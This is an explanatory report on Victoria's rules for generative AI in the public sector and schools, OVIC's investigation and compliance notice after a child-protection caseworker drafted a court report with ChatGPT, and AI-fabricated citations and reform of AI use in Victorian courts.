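# Generative AI in Victoria, Australia: public-sector rules and the child-protection ChatGPT case

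## What may Victorian public servants and state schools do with generative AI?

Victoria is an Australian state with its own parliament, courts, public schools and privacy law for public bodies, the Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014. When a Victorian public servant or state-school teacher types someone's name into ChatGPT, it is therefore mainly state rules that apply. Since late 2024, those rules have expressly allowed generative AI at work, on conditions that depend on the tool and what the user enters into it.

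Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. It learns patterns from its training material and predicts a plausible response, which may be false. The same prompt can produce different answers. Public chatbots pose a further problem for government because each prompt goes to the company that runs the chatbot, often overseas, and the company may keep it.

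The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) regulates privacy, information security and freedom of information in the state. It publishes guidance, investigates breaches and can issue a compliance notice, which is a binding order to take specific actions by set dates. The state's child-protection service received one in 2024, after a caseworker used ChatGPT to draft a court report.

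OVIC has no AI-specific statute to enforce, so it applies the ten Information Privacy Principles (IPPs) in the 2014 Act, which govern how public bodies handle personal information. IPP 3, on quality, and IPP 4, on security, come up often. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) explains that, under IPP 3, a body that collects, uses or discloses personal information must take reasonable steps to keep it correct, complete and current. Under IPP 4, the body must also take reasonable steps to prevent people from misusing or losing that information, or from seeing, changing or releasing it without authority. The core duties are in IPP 3.1 and IPP 4.1.

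IPP 3.1 requires an agency to take "reasonable steps" to prevent errors, so an error is a breach only if the agency did too little, in the circumstances, to prevent it. For generative AI, OVIC's guidance suggests that these steps include staff training, human review of output, correct access permissions and a plan for handling leaks. OVIC also warns agencies that they cannot excuse a breach by saying that the AI caused it.

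### The Administrative Guideline

*The safe and responsible use of Generative AI* (2024), the Victorian Department of Premier and Cabinet's Administrative Guideline 2024/07, gives general permission to use these tools. Jeremi Moule, then the department's Secretary, signed it on 27 November 2024. It sets minimum requirements for every public service body and public entity in the state, and for employees, contractors, consultants and volunteers with access to those organisations' information. The department only encourages "special bodies", a separate category in the Public Administration Act 2004, to follow the guideline.

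The guideline has six safeguards:

1. Staff use agency-approved tools ahead of publicly available ones.
2. Only publicly available information may go into a tool that the organisation has not approved. An approved tool may take more, up to the protective marking (the sensitivity label on government information) that the organisation has chosen for it.
3. Organisations make sure that staff know their responsibilities and the risks.
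4. Organisations monitor the use of both kinds of tool.
5. Staff remain accountable for the accuracy and quality of their work.
6. Staff keep meeting their existing legal duties, including those on privacy, human rights, public records and intellectual property.

The second safeguard has the most practical effect. An agency-approved tool is one that has passed the organisation's own privacy, cyber security and legal assessments. A publicly available tool, such as the free version of ChatGPT, is one that government has neither bought nor assessed. Information counts as publicly available only if the public already knows it or someone has approved its release. Staff therefore may not enter an unreleased internal spreadsheet into an unapproved tool, even if it contains nothing secret or personal.

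Companion guidance from the Victorian Government gives examples of permitted and prohibited uses. A public servant who loses a venue a week before a public workshop may ask a public chatbot for alternatives, then ring the venues to confirm. Another may have a tool summarise a think tank's published 500-page report, provided she checks the summary against the pages it cites. Public servants may not paste an email chain with a difficult stakeholder into a public tool, or upload vendors' tender documents for one to rank. They also may not have a tool edit a retreat's group photo to add executives who left early, mainly because the photo is a record of the event and the code of conduct forbids knowingly making a false record.

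An organisation can depart from the guideline, but if it does or intends to, section 36A(3) of the Public Administration Act requires its head to give written reasons to the Secretary of the Department of Premier and Cabinet. The guideline does not require the Secretary's approval or provide for the reasons to be published, so an outsider would have trouble finding out how often organisations have used the clause. Individual staff could breach the public sector code of conduct, for instance by relying on unverified AI content to support a decision.

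The department promised to review the guideline periodically, but it does not seem to have published a second version. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) still cites the guideline to support its position on public information. The companion guidance still describes Victoria's AI Assurance Framework, the state's planned tool for applying a national framework of June 2024, as forthcoming.

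### Decisions and assessments

The guideline states that staff "should not use Generative AI tools to make decisions, undertake assessments" or take other administrative actions. Read literally, this would rule out a great deal, and it does not distinguish between approved and unapproved tools. But the sentence appears in an explanatory passage on how the technology works, outside the six safeguards, so it is unclear whether a department head would owe the Secretary written reasons for letting an approved tool assess applications for a service. The companion guidance limits the advice to actions that may have consequences for individuals, groups or organisations.

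OVIC distinguishes between kinds of tool and comes close to ruling out publicly available ones. It says agencies should not use them to formulate decisions, undertake assessments or perform other administrative functions that may have consequences for individuals. In its example, a public servant has a public chatbot write a report on whether a prisoner should get parole, including the evaluation of risk, and recommends refusal based on the output alone. A supervisor spots the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report, which spares the prisoner the worst consequences. In OVIC's view, the agency has still contravened at least four principles, because the prisoner's details have gone to a company overseas and cannot be retrieved.

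OVIC asks for care with enterprise tools, which are products that an agency buys and runs inside its own secure systems, such as a suitably configured Microsoft 365 Copilot. An enterprise tool must still pass the assessments to become agency-approved. In June 2026 OVIC revised both of its guidance documents to clarify what it expects when generative AI plays a part in decisions. The care it asks for with enterprise tools now expressly extends to the earlier steps of a decision, such as research, a summary of the evidence or a recommendation, if the step significantly influences or materially assists the result.

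OVIC also expects agencies to complete privacy impact assessments before buying a generative AI tool. In each assessment, the agency works out how it will use the tool, what could go wrong for the people whose information it holds, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A single assessment for the whole agency will probably not be enough, because OVIC wants one for each function or business unit that uses the tool in a distinct way. It accepts that agencies may have to decide against using the tool for some high-risk functions.

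On paper, the department advises against something that OVIC would allow with precautions. The department tells agencies to read its guideline together with the regulators' guidance, so a cautious official would follow whichever is stricter. OVIC's version probably better fits how people work. An official is more likely to ask a chatbot to summarise a file than to ask it whether to grant an application, and a bad summary can determine the outcome just as surely.

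### Why a summary can breach privacy law

Under OVIC's reading of the law, an AI summary can count as a new *collection* of personal information, even when the agency already holds the source document. This applies, for example, when an official asks an enterprise tool for the main points of "John Smith's CV".

The Act's definition of personal information explains this. It covers recorded information or opinion about an identifiable person, "whether true or not". (Health information falls under a separate Act.) A generated summary gives the agency a new record about John Smith, which may be wrong or may contain an opinion that no person has formed.

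Treating the summary as a collection matters because IPP 1 then applies. The agency must need the information for one of its functions, collect it lawfully, fairly and without unreasonable intrusion, and give the person notice. If the summary were only a *use* of the old CV, the agency would mainly have to consider under IPP 2 whether that use suited the purpose for which it first obtained the CV.

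OVIC illustrates the difference with an example. A manager cannot attend a meeting about a staff conduct investigation and asks an AI assistant to follow it for him. In his absence, the human resources team instead discusses a different employee's request for family violence leave. The next day, he asks the assistant for the main points and receives the details of that request. He has done nothing underhand, but he had no need to know those details, so generating the recap would likely contravene IPP 1.1. OVIC is also wary of such tools in its own meetings. According to iTnews' *OVIC sets limits on GenAI tool use in external meetings*, it expects outsiders to say at the start which AI tool they are using and how they will handle its output. Its staff may take part "at a high level only" if the subject is sensitive.

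OVIC's best hypothetical concerns a separate problem, accuracy. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department, setting out her allegations, the serious harm she suffered and the remedy she wants, including $20,000 in compensation. The complaint officer reads it once, asks an enterprise AI tool to cut it to two pages, and emails the result to the department for a response. The department agrees that the conduct occurred but insists it was trivial and offers $1,000. She refuses, and the regulator closes the complaint. When she asks how a government body could read her account and value it so little, the officer explains that the department had received an AI summary. She reads the summary and finds that it omits crucial parts of her allegations and understates the harm.

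The regulator that used the tool probably breached IPP 3, which covers completeness as well as accuracy. A summary a tenth as long as the complaint has to omit most of what the complainant wrote, so it could mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A leak is not the issue, because the tool was an enterprise product and the department was always going to hear about the complaint. The merits of the department's offer do not change this assessment.

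OVIC's stated reason is that the regulator did not take reasonable steps to make sure the information was accurate and complete. It does not list the missing steps, but the officer could have compared the summary with the original before sending it, or attached the 20 pages. Perhaps the department would not have offered more even if it had read them, but the duty under IPP 3 applies to the information, so the regulator would probably have breached it either way.

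### Growing use, distant audit

While these rules were taking shape, the state's Labor government was pushing for more AI in the public service. On 4 December 2025 it responded to a review of the service by Helen Silver, a former Secretary of the Department of Premier and Cabinet. The response, the Victorian Government's *Ensuring the public sector is focused on what matters most* (2025), was mostly about savings, which it put at more than $4 billion, but it also promised a digitisation and AI program to speed up business approvals. Silver had recommended an AI Centre of Excellence under the Department of Government Services, which was also responsible for the companion guidance. The Victorian Government's *Appendix A*, which lists its position on each recommendation, marks the centre as "Support in principle" and does not commit funding to it.

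The AI Mission Statement followed in January 2026 and aimed chiefly to attract investors and data centres (Victorian Government, 2026). Public sector adoption was the last of its six "pillars". The government hoped its own use of AI would send a "strong market signal" to industry. It promised review and assurance mechanisms without specifying them, and warned elsewhere that too much red tape could slow local AI development.

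The statement's main evidence is VicGov Chat, a closed chatbot that the Department of Government Services built with Cenitex, a government technology provider, as an alternative to public tools. About 1,000 staff tried it between April and July 2025, and around 80% of users reported that it saved them time. The government then opened it to all departments and agencies. The 80% figure reflects users' impressions of speed, and the government published nothing alongside it on how often the output was wrong, which is what matters under IPP 3. The statement also describes a pilot at the Coroners Court, where a tool in an isolated environment searches large volumes of case material for key information, partly to spare staff from traumatic content. The purpose is sympathetic, but the use is very close to the "earlier steps" that worry OVIC.

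The Victorian Auditor-General's Office also rolled out Microsoft Copilot internally, along with an AI policy and staff training, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26*. In November 2026, iTnews reported that the State Revenue Office, which collects state taxes, was expanding its use of AI in its contact centre (*State Revenue Office Vic expands AI use in its contact centre*).

For now, it is largely up to agencies to check that they follow the rules. They monitor their own staff, and OVIC expects them to report it when someone puts personal information into a public tool. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office had planned an audit for 2027–28, titled *Use of generative artificial intelligence in the Victorian public sector*, to examine whether agencies comply with the Department of Premier and Cabinet's safeguards. In June 2026, the Auditor-General's *Annual Plan 2026–27* (2026) renamed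 the audit and moved it to 2028–29 without giving a reason for the delay.

The office has also changed the audit's question and now plans to examine, in *Using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, whether agencies are supporting staff to use AI responsibly. The new question is broader because it includes AI that is not generative, but it is also less demanding, since an agency could offer excellent training and still have staff who paste case notes into ChatGPT. The audit year begins in July 2028, more than three and a half years after the guideline took effect.

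The Liberal-National coalition won the state election of 28 November 2026, ending 12 years of Labor rule (Xinhua, *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria*, 2026). Three days later the new government announced that it would abolish the Department of Government Services in its current form and divide its functions among other departments. The Premier of Victoria's *A fresh start for the Victorian Public Service* (2026) also names a new Secretary of the Department of Premier and Cabinet, Dean Yates, who will have the power to amend the guideline. The announcement does not mention the AI rules, so they presumably still apply for now. The Department of Government Services built VicGov Chat, maintained the practical guidance and was supposed to host the Centre of Excellence, and the government has not yet said who will take over that work.

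### State schools

The Victorian education department blocked ChatGPT in state schools in 2023 but had moved to conditional permission by August 2025. Its policy from that month allows schools to use generative AI tools if they comply with the policy's requirements and consider its guidance, including on privacy and personal data (Victorian Department of Education, 2025). The requirements apply in every context where a school uses the technology. The department designed the policy to complement a national framework for schools, which has six principles and 25 guiding statements on safe and ethical use.

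The Department of Premier and Cabinet's Administrative Guideline tells schools to apply the education department's policy, and notes that sector policies may be stricter than the guideline. The Information Privacy Principles (IPPs) also apply, and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) has written a scenario for teachers. In it, a teacher wants to email a student's parents about the student's behaviour and marks. She enters her notes from the whole term into a publicly available tool, dislikes the tone of the draft and generates another. The second draft has a different tone but also expresses a different opinion of the student, and she sends it. The parents question who wrote the email and are not satisfied that generating such content about their child was necessary.

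OVIC finds breaches of five provisions here. Three concern collection, because the tool has created new personal information about the child. The other two concern security and the transfer of data outside Victoria, and moving to an approved tool could fix both. That would not resolve the parents' complaint, because the school would still have to show that it needed an AI-generated opinion of their child. A teacher who only wants help with tone could ask for a polite template with no student details and add the facts herself.

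## What went wrong in the child-protection case, and what did the regulator order?

In or around September 2023, more than a year before the Administrative Guideline took effect, a caseworker in Victoria's Child Protection service used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing (DFFH) runs the service. Most public information about the case comes from OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, released on 24 September 2024. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *GenAI in the workplace*, describes OVIC as the first privacy commissioner in Australia to make findings about an employee's use of generative AI at work.

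### How the report reached the court

Child Protection had learned that the parents of a young child were facing criminal charges. The alleged offences were not against the child, but within days the service decided that the child was at unacceptable risk, and the Children's Court made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The service then sought a final order, which required a Protection Application Report. In this report, the caseworker assesses the risks to the child and the parents' capacity to keep the child safe. The court uses it to decide whether the child needs protection and, if so, what order to make.

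The caseworker, whom OVIC does not name, drafted this report with ChatGPT. The team manager reviewed and approved it, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a DFFH lawyer read it and found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate. The lawyer suspected ChatGPT had been used and alerted Child Protection. In an interview, the caseworker admitted using the tool but denied entering anyone's personal information. DFFH arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one, told the people affected, and notified OVIC in December 2023. After preliminary inquiries, OVIC opened a formal investigation in March 2024.

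In the worst error, the report first described one of the child's toys as evidence of risk, then later listed the same toy as a strength of the parents. It said they had provided "age-appropriate toys" and treated this as a sign of their efforts to nurture the child's development. The caseworker and the manager both missed the contradiction, though anyone who read the whole report with the case in mind could have caught it.

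DFFH told OVIC that the surrounding text was too positive about the adults and played down the danger. Other passages were so simple that they understated possible long-term effects on the child. Some sentences made no sense, and the spelling was sometimes American.

OVIC found that the errors did not change what Child Protection or the court decided about the child. But the mother, the father and the child's carer described feeling anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT.

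### Did the caseworker enter names?

Neither DFFH nor OVIC could see what the caseworker had typed, because ChatGPT stores prompts and answers in the user's own account and an employer's browsing logs record only visits to the site. The caseworker claimed to have removed names and identifying details, and to have checked and edited the output. They resigned, which limited how far DFFH could question them, and OVIC does not list an interview with them among the steps of its investigation.

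OVIC applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and found it more likely than not that the caseworker had entered personal information, including names, into ChatGPT. The passages with signs of ChatGPT use frequently included people's names, along with other personal details. OVIC doubted that a caseworker trying to save time would remove every identifying detail and then put it all back. It also doubted the claim of careful checking, because the error about the toy had remained. Colleagues told DFFH that the caseworker had typed in clients' names while showing them how to use ChatGPT.

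The evidence is circumstantial, and the colleagues were describing other occasions. It still seems enough to meet the civil standard, because the caseworker's account implies that the same person carefully anonymised a whole case but did not notice the toy.

The facts of a child-protection case can identify a family without any names, and they would then still be personal information. The denial also matters only to whether personal information was disclosed to OpenAI. Even if it were true, ChatGPT still produced inaccurate text about a real family, and the caseworker put that text before a court.

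### How far had it spread?

The caseworker admitted using ChatGPT regularly for about a month before the incident, including for case notes, letters to clients and two other court reports. Colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer. None admitted using it themselves.

DFFH then had senior Child Protection staff review all 796 cases that the caseworker's unit had handled over 12 months. They found signs of ChatGPT in 100, in documents such as court reports, case plans and risk assessments. That count is uncertain because the reviewers had no prompts to check against and had to rely on clues such as American spelling, strange terminology and gushing praise of parents. One sample describes a family home with "overflowing trash cans", a phrase few Australians would write. The unit also had broader problems with the thoroughness of its risk assessments,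 so reviewers often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from ordinary poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed. The true figure could be lower than 100, or higher, since a worker who edited the output well would have left no trace. It is also weak evidence about the rest of Child Protection, because DFFH reviewed only the unit it already had reason to worry about.

The reviewers thought none of the other documents had the same potential to distort a risk assessment as the withdrawn court report. OVIC looked at nine samples and agreed. It added that staff had probably entered personal information to produce them, which would mean OpenAI had received a large amount of highly sensitive material.

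DFFH also checked its access logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. The logs did not show what they typed, so the figure does not distinguish a single curious visit from daily use on case files. In April 2024 the department's Chief Information Officer emailed all of these employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied, with uses such as translation, essay writing and an Outlook macro. Anyone who had pasted in a client's history was unlikely to answer a request worded that way. OVIC concluded that DFFH did not know how much its staff were using ChatGPT, what for, or whether the uses were appropriate.

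### Why OVIC held the department responsible

DFFH said the caseworker had breached several provisions of its acceptable-use policy for technology. But IPP 3.1, on accuracy, and IPP 4.1, on security, both require the organisation to take reasonable steps, so OVIC examined what DFFH had done to prevent such a breach. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how much harm an error or leak could do, and whether the organisation could have foreseen the problem. Child protection files are among the most sensitive a government body holds, and courts and officials use them to decide whether children can live at home. DFFH also knew of the risks of generative AI, because it had briefed managers on them in three sessions in May 2023, some months before the incident.

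Those sessions were the only measure that dealt with generative AI. DFFH expected managers to pass the message on to their teams, which OVIC did not think was an effective way to educate a workforce. Otherwise the department relied on general policies, online privacy and security modules, human rights training and the public sector code of conduct. It had no rule on whether staff could use ChatGPT, no training for ordinary staff on how such tools work, and no technical block. OVIC therefore found that DFFH had breached both principles and that the breaches were serious enough for a compliance notice.

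DFFH did not list the manager's sign-off among its controls. OVIC did not explore why the sign-off failed, or whether the manager knew what the team apparently knew about the caseworker's habit.

Before it could issue a notice, OVIC also had to consider whether DFFH had since fixed the problem. The department had published guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, shortly after the incident, telling staff to keep client and case information out of public tools and to avoid using them for child-protection queries. OVIC thought the content was broadly sound but weakened by a general instruction that staff do their own risk assessments. DFFH promoted the guidance in newsletters and emails, and held two lunchtime sessions, which drew 550 and 500 people but dealt mostly with phishing and other outside threats. Later it began to monitor its logs and send automatic reminders to staff who opened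 certain AI tools. It could block websites, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any generative AI tools.

OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". DFFH could not guarantee that staff would read or follow its guidance, and it could not check what they entered. OVIC's judgement is reasonable for a service in which one bad report could leave a child in danger. But it does not show that clear guidance had failed, because the caseworker used ChatGPT before the guidance existed.

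### DFFH's reply

Peta McCannon, DFFH's Secretary, replied on 18 September 2024. She accepted that the department had breached both principles and should have done more. But she contended that this was "an isolated incident", that staff use of generative AI was "not prolific", and that OVIC had not found any staff using it to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC disputed the last point because it had found that the caseworker used ChatGPT to generate content for a court report about a child, which is very sensitive work.

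OVIC is clearly right about this, and McCannon had conceded the unauthorised use earlier in the same letter. The word "isolated" is also hard to reconcile with the caseworker's admission about two other court reports. The best defence of it is that reviewers found no other document with the same potential for harm. McCannon also cited OVIC as confirming that possible ChatGPT use had not affected decisions in any of the unit's other cases, but OVIC had reported only the reviewers' narrower view about potential effects on risk assessments. Her statement that nobody could definitively confirm what the caseworker had typed was better supported, though OVIC had never claimed to be certain.

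### The compliance notice

Rachel Dixon, then the Privacy and Data Protection Deputy Commissioner, signed the notice on 3 September 2024. It ordered DFFH to take six actions:

1. Direct Child Protection staff not to use web-based or other external generative AI text tools in their official duties. OVIC extended the deadline for this by a week, to 24 September 2024.
2. Block those staff from 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, by 5 November 2024, and keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026.
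3. Scan regularly for similar new tools over the same two years, so that it could block them too.
4. Prevent those staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, again until 5 November 2026.
5. Notify OVIC as it completed each of the first four actions, and explain how.
6. Report to OVIC on how well those actions were working, on 3 March and 3 September in both 2025 and 2026.

The notice bound DFFH only in relation to Child Protection staff, even though OVIC had noted that many other parts of the department handle sensitive information. iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* incorrectly described the direction as going to "all staff". The blocking list also left out AI features in common search engines. Blocking tools on the department's systems would not stop caseworkers from using them on their own phones, where only the direction would apply.

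Failing to comply with a notice is an indictable offence, with a penalty of 600 penalty units for an individual and 3,000 for a body corporate. A penalty unit is a sum the state resets each year. DFFH had 28 days to ask the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal to review the decision. It could also apply to OVIC at any time in the two years to remove the second, third or fourth action if it could show that it had better controls, but OVIC warned that it would expect "the highest standards of verifiable evidence".

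Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that on 16 October 2024 the upper-house member Georgie Crozier asked the Minister for Children, Lizzie Blandthorn, to confirm that DFFH had complied with the direction. Blandthorn said the department was acting on OVIC's recommendations, but did not directly confirm compliance. Crozier then asked her to guarantee that DFFH had identified every child-protection document that staff might have drafted with AI. Blandthorn called this "perfectly valid" and said she had asked the department the same thing, but she gave no guarantee.

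Very little has emerged since. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) summarises the investigation and the notice but does not mention the monitoring report that was due in March 2025. Nobody raised the notice when OVIC appeared at a February 2026 hearing for the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026). The Information Commissioner, Sean Morrison, said at the hearing that OVIC now uses preliminary inquiries more often, because a full investigation can take six months or a year when OVIC only wants the agency to comply. This may well be more efficient, but it probably means fewer public accounts as detailed as the one on this case.

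DFFH's four monitoring reports do not appear to be public, and OVIC has not posted any on its page about the case. The duties to block, scan and prevent staff from using Copilot ended on 5 November 2026. A month later, neither OVIC nor DFFH seems to have said publicly whether the blocks are still in place. The direction to staff may still apply, because the first action states no end date. The IPPs and the Administrative Guideline apply in any case.

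### Was a ban justified?

Part of OVIC's argument depended on what language models could do in 2024. In his foreword to the investigation, Morrison wrote that they "do not use reasoning or understand context". At a hearing that November for the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2022/23* (2024), Dixon similarly said that context was critical to understanding the risks, and that general-purpose tools such as Copilot were too unreliable to trust.

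That argument is much weaker at the end of 2026. Models now reason far better over long documents, and a current one given the whole file would very likely identify that the same toy was both a warning sign and a strength. OVIC said that its position reflected the tools' limitations at the time, and that the risks might change if models became better at understanding context.

Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether the error occurred because ChatGPT misinterpreted the case. OVIC inferred that ChatGPT had received information about the case and misinterpreted it, but the caseworker described using the tool to turn dot points into full paragraphs. If the prompt was a short list of the parents' strengths that included toys and left out the risks, ChatGPT had no information about the risks to misinterpret, and a much better model might have written the same sentence.

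The disclosure argument has held up better, because a family's details leave DFFH's control when they are entered into a public chatbot, however capable it is. When OVIC announced its findings, Morrison said that some uses of generative AI may be beneficial, but that the privacy risks were sometimes "simply too great". The disclosure risk seems sufficient reason to block the use of publicly available tools with child-protection files. It is a much weaker reason to ban Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is an enterprise tool. That ban had to rest mainly on concerns about accuracy and checking, and McCannon accepted that insufficiently checked output could pose a significant risk even when the tool was secure.

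Staff would still need to check the output of better models. Dixon told the 2024 hearing that nobody expects to deploy AI "without having to read everything it writes". The caseworker claimed to have checked the text, and the manager signed it off. Greater accuracy could make lapses in checking more likely, since a manager who has found nothing wrong in fifty reports will probably skim the next one. A Protection Application Report is also supposed to contain the caseworker's own assessment. If a chatbot wrote the assessment submitted under the caseworker's name, the judge may be relying on a professional judgement that nobody made.

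OVIC was concerned that DFFH could not see what its staff were typing. A different remedy would be an approved tool that keeps prompts where DFFH can inspect them, which would have settled the dispute over names very quickly. OVIC's concern is a good reason to keep caseworkers off public chatbots, but not to keep them off every tool indefinitely.

OVIC did not try to measure the ban's downsides. The caseworker had wanted to save time and write more professionally, which are reasonable aims. The blocked tools included Grammarly and QuillBot, which many people use mainly to tidy their prose. OVIC accepted that some uses might carry less risk but left it to DFFH to prove this, and there is no public sign that DFFH tried.

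The ban on public tools was justified in 2024 and, for case information, would still be justified now. The Copilot ban is better seen as a pause, and two years was a sensible length. Renewing it would require newer evidence, such as a trial on old case files that recorded how often the tool made serious errors and how often caseworkers and managers caught them.

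## How does Victorian law deal with AI in court and with sexual deepfakes?

In the child-protection case, a department lawyer raised the alarm because the report read oddly. Lawyers have since put AI-fabricated citations before the courts. These refer to judgments or quotations that do not exist, and they are harder to spot because they can look exactly like real citations until somebody tries to find the source.

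### Two cases of false citations

In August 2025, the defence used AI to help prepare written submissions in a Supreme Court of Victoria murder case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*. The accused was a boy who had killed a woman in Melbourne. According to AAP's *Judge sprays lawyers for filing error-riddled AI papers*, the prosecution, the defence and two psychiatrists all agreed that schizophrenic delusions had left him mentally impaired. Justice Elliott had asked for the submissions on a separate issue, and the two sides made them jointly.

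CBS News reported that the judge's associates, who help him with research, could not find the cited cases and asked the defence for copies. The submissions also contained invented quotations from a speech in the state parliament. Hearsay's *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (2025) recounts that Elliott called for a revised version, which cited legislation that did not exist.

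The prosecutor had received the submissions and had not checked them either, according to Euronews (2025). Opponents normally have reason to look up each other's cases, but here the two sides agreed. The errors delayed the case by 24 hours, after which Elliott found the boy not guilty because of mental impairment. Since both sides agreed about his condition, the false citations probably did not put the verdict at risk. Elliott still told the lawyers that using AI was unacceptable unless they "independently and thoroughly verified" what it produced.

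The second case arose in a federal court. Victoria's own courts are the Supreme Court, which includes the Court of Appeal, and the County, Magistrates', Children's and Coroners Courts. The Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT) is also a state body. The High Court, the Federal Court and the Federal Circuit and Family Court are federal and make their own rules, but a Victorian solicitor who appears in them still answers to the Victorian regulator.

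This solicitor, whom the Federal Circuit and Family Court calls "Mr Dayal", gave the court an AI-generated list and summary of authorities with inaccurate citations. Judge Amanda Humphreys accepted his apology and thought he was unlikely to do it again, but she considered an investigation to be in the public interest, according to Lawyers Weekly's *First-ever Aussie lawyer sanctioned for AI use*. On 19 August 2025, five days after the ruling in the murder case, the regulator varied his practising certificate. He could no longer run his own practice, work as a principal or handle trust money, and could practise only as an employee, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the 'Mr Dayal' matter* (2025). Information Age's *First Australian lawyer penalised for AI blunder* adds that he had to work under supervision for two years and report to the regulator every quarter.

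That is a heavy penalty for a lawyer who had apologised, but the regulator left him able to work. The supervision addresses the actual failure, that nobody checked the list before it reached the judge.

### The law reform inquiry

In May 2024, the state government asked the Victorian Law Reform Commission (VLRC), its adviser on changes to the law, to look at AI in the state's courts and at VCAT. The VLRC's report, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2026), reached parliament on 3 February 2026 with 30 recommendations.

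The Victorian Law Reform Commission's (VLRC) best evidence on lawyers' use of AI comes from a 2025 census by the Victorian legal regulator, with a sample of 1,887 practising certificate holders. In the chapter *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*, the VLRC reports that 36.7% used AI in their practice. Of those users, 35.1% used it weekly and another 25.2% daily. They used general tools such as ChatGPT more often than products built for lawyers. About 40% of users used AI for legal research and case analysis, the kind of work that produces fabricated citations. The VLRC thinks actual use is likely higher than 36.7%, because some lawyers may not realise that a familiar product now contains AI.

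The VLRC's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* also reports the same census's results on checking and guidance. Some 96% of lawyers agreed that they had a duty to keep their AI use within their professional obligations, but only 29.1% had read the courts' existing guidelines on the subject. About 76% of respondents said they cross-checked AI output against other sources for legal accuracy. These figures are self-reported, and lawyers who never check may be reluctant to admit it.

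The VLRC recommended eight principles for AI in courts:

- fair and unbiased treatment
- clear responsibility for AI use, with judges remaining independent
- openness about how courts use AI
- a fair process, including the right to challenge decisions
- protection of private information
- better access to the courts
- efficient courts that work well
- continuing human supervision of AI

Nobody who responded to the inquiry opposed adopting these principles. The VLRC's explanations make them more specific. Under the second principle, for instance, anyone who uses AI in a court remains responsible for the work and should take reasonable steps to verify the output independently. Under the fourth, a court that lets AI materially influence a decision should notify the people whose rights it significantly affects.

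Most of the practical effect depends on the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recommendations*. The VLRC recommended that the Supreme Court expand its guidelines for litigants to include clear steps for checking AI output, and that VCAT and every other Victorian court adopt them. It also called for public guidelines prohibiting judges from using AI to decide cases, a published inventory of the courts' AI tools that is updated each year, and an assurance framework for assessing new uses. An expert group would monitor whether the Evidence Act 2008 remains adequate.

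The VLRC did not propose AI-specific legislation. *Is legislative reform necessary for safe use of AI in courts and tribunals?* gives three reasons: consultation had not identified clear gaps in existing law, courts were only beginning to use AI, and national regulation was still developing. Courts could already issue practice notes, which are published directions on how to conduct cases. A chief justice can revise a practice note much faster than parliament can amend an Act.

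This seems right for fabricated citations, since lawyers already have a duty not to mislead a court. But guidelines only work if people read them, and most lawyers had not. The VLRC suggested that turning them into a practice note might raise awareness.

### The argument over disclosure

The bigger disagreement was over whether people should have to tell a court they had used AI. VCAT's preliminary view was that they should disclose its use in submissions, affidavits and evidence. OVIC wanted guidelines to stress the importance of disclosure, and 68% of lawyers in the census thought it should be compulsory in litigation. The Supreme Court disagreed. Its representatives told the VLRC that what mattered was whether submissions were accurate and helpful, which a disclosure would not establish.

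The VLRC agreed with the Supreme Court. Generative AI is now part of products such as Word and Google, so people may use it without knowing and fail to disclose it. A blanket disclosure rule could also produce so many disclosures that judges would learn little from any of them.

One example in the inquiry shows why a court might not want to discourage the use of AI. A man with limited reading and writing skills had repeatedly failed to produce a usable statement of claim in the Federal Circuit and Family Court. He then used ChatGPT to produce a readable one, and told the court he had done so. A representative of the court said that the statement was still his narrative, and that without the tool the court might have struck out his claim.

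He disclosed his use voluntarily, though, which helped the court understand what it was reading. InTouch, a centre that works with migrant and refugee communities on family violence, wanted compulsory disclosure partly because it might prompt someone to help a person with limited English and make sure the document was accurate. The VLRC's point about accuracy does not really address this reason.

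The Victorian Bar's proposal is harder to dismiss. It wanted lawyers to disclose generative AI use in written submissions and certify that the author had directly verified the content. The VLRC rejected certification too, relying on the Supreme Court's view that it was unnecessary. But a certificate would at least require a named person to state that they had checked the content. In the murder case, nobody had signed the submissions when they were filed. Requiring a certificate for every submission, whether or not the author used AI, would also avoid the problem of people not knowing whether they had used it.

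### What the courts now require

The Supreme Court issued its practice note on 14 May 2026, replacing its May 2024 guidelines. It applies to lawyers, litigants with or without a lawyer, and witnesses, including experts. It permits them to use AI to prepare court documents if they follow its conditions (Supreme Court of Victoria (2026)).

The practice note requires users to verify AI content with "meaningful human control". They should confirm that every case, statute, book or article exists and supports the point for which they cite it, and that every quotation is accurate. They must check these against a reliable source, such as the free legal database AustLII. Asking the same chatbot or another one whether the citations are real does not count, but users may read the original judgment inside an AI research product.

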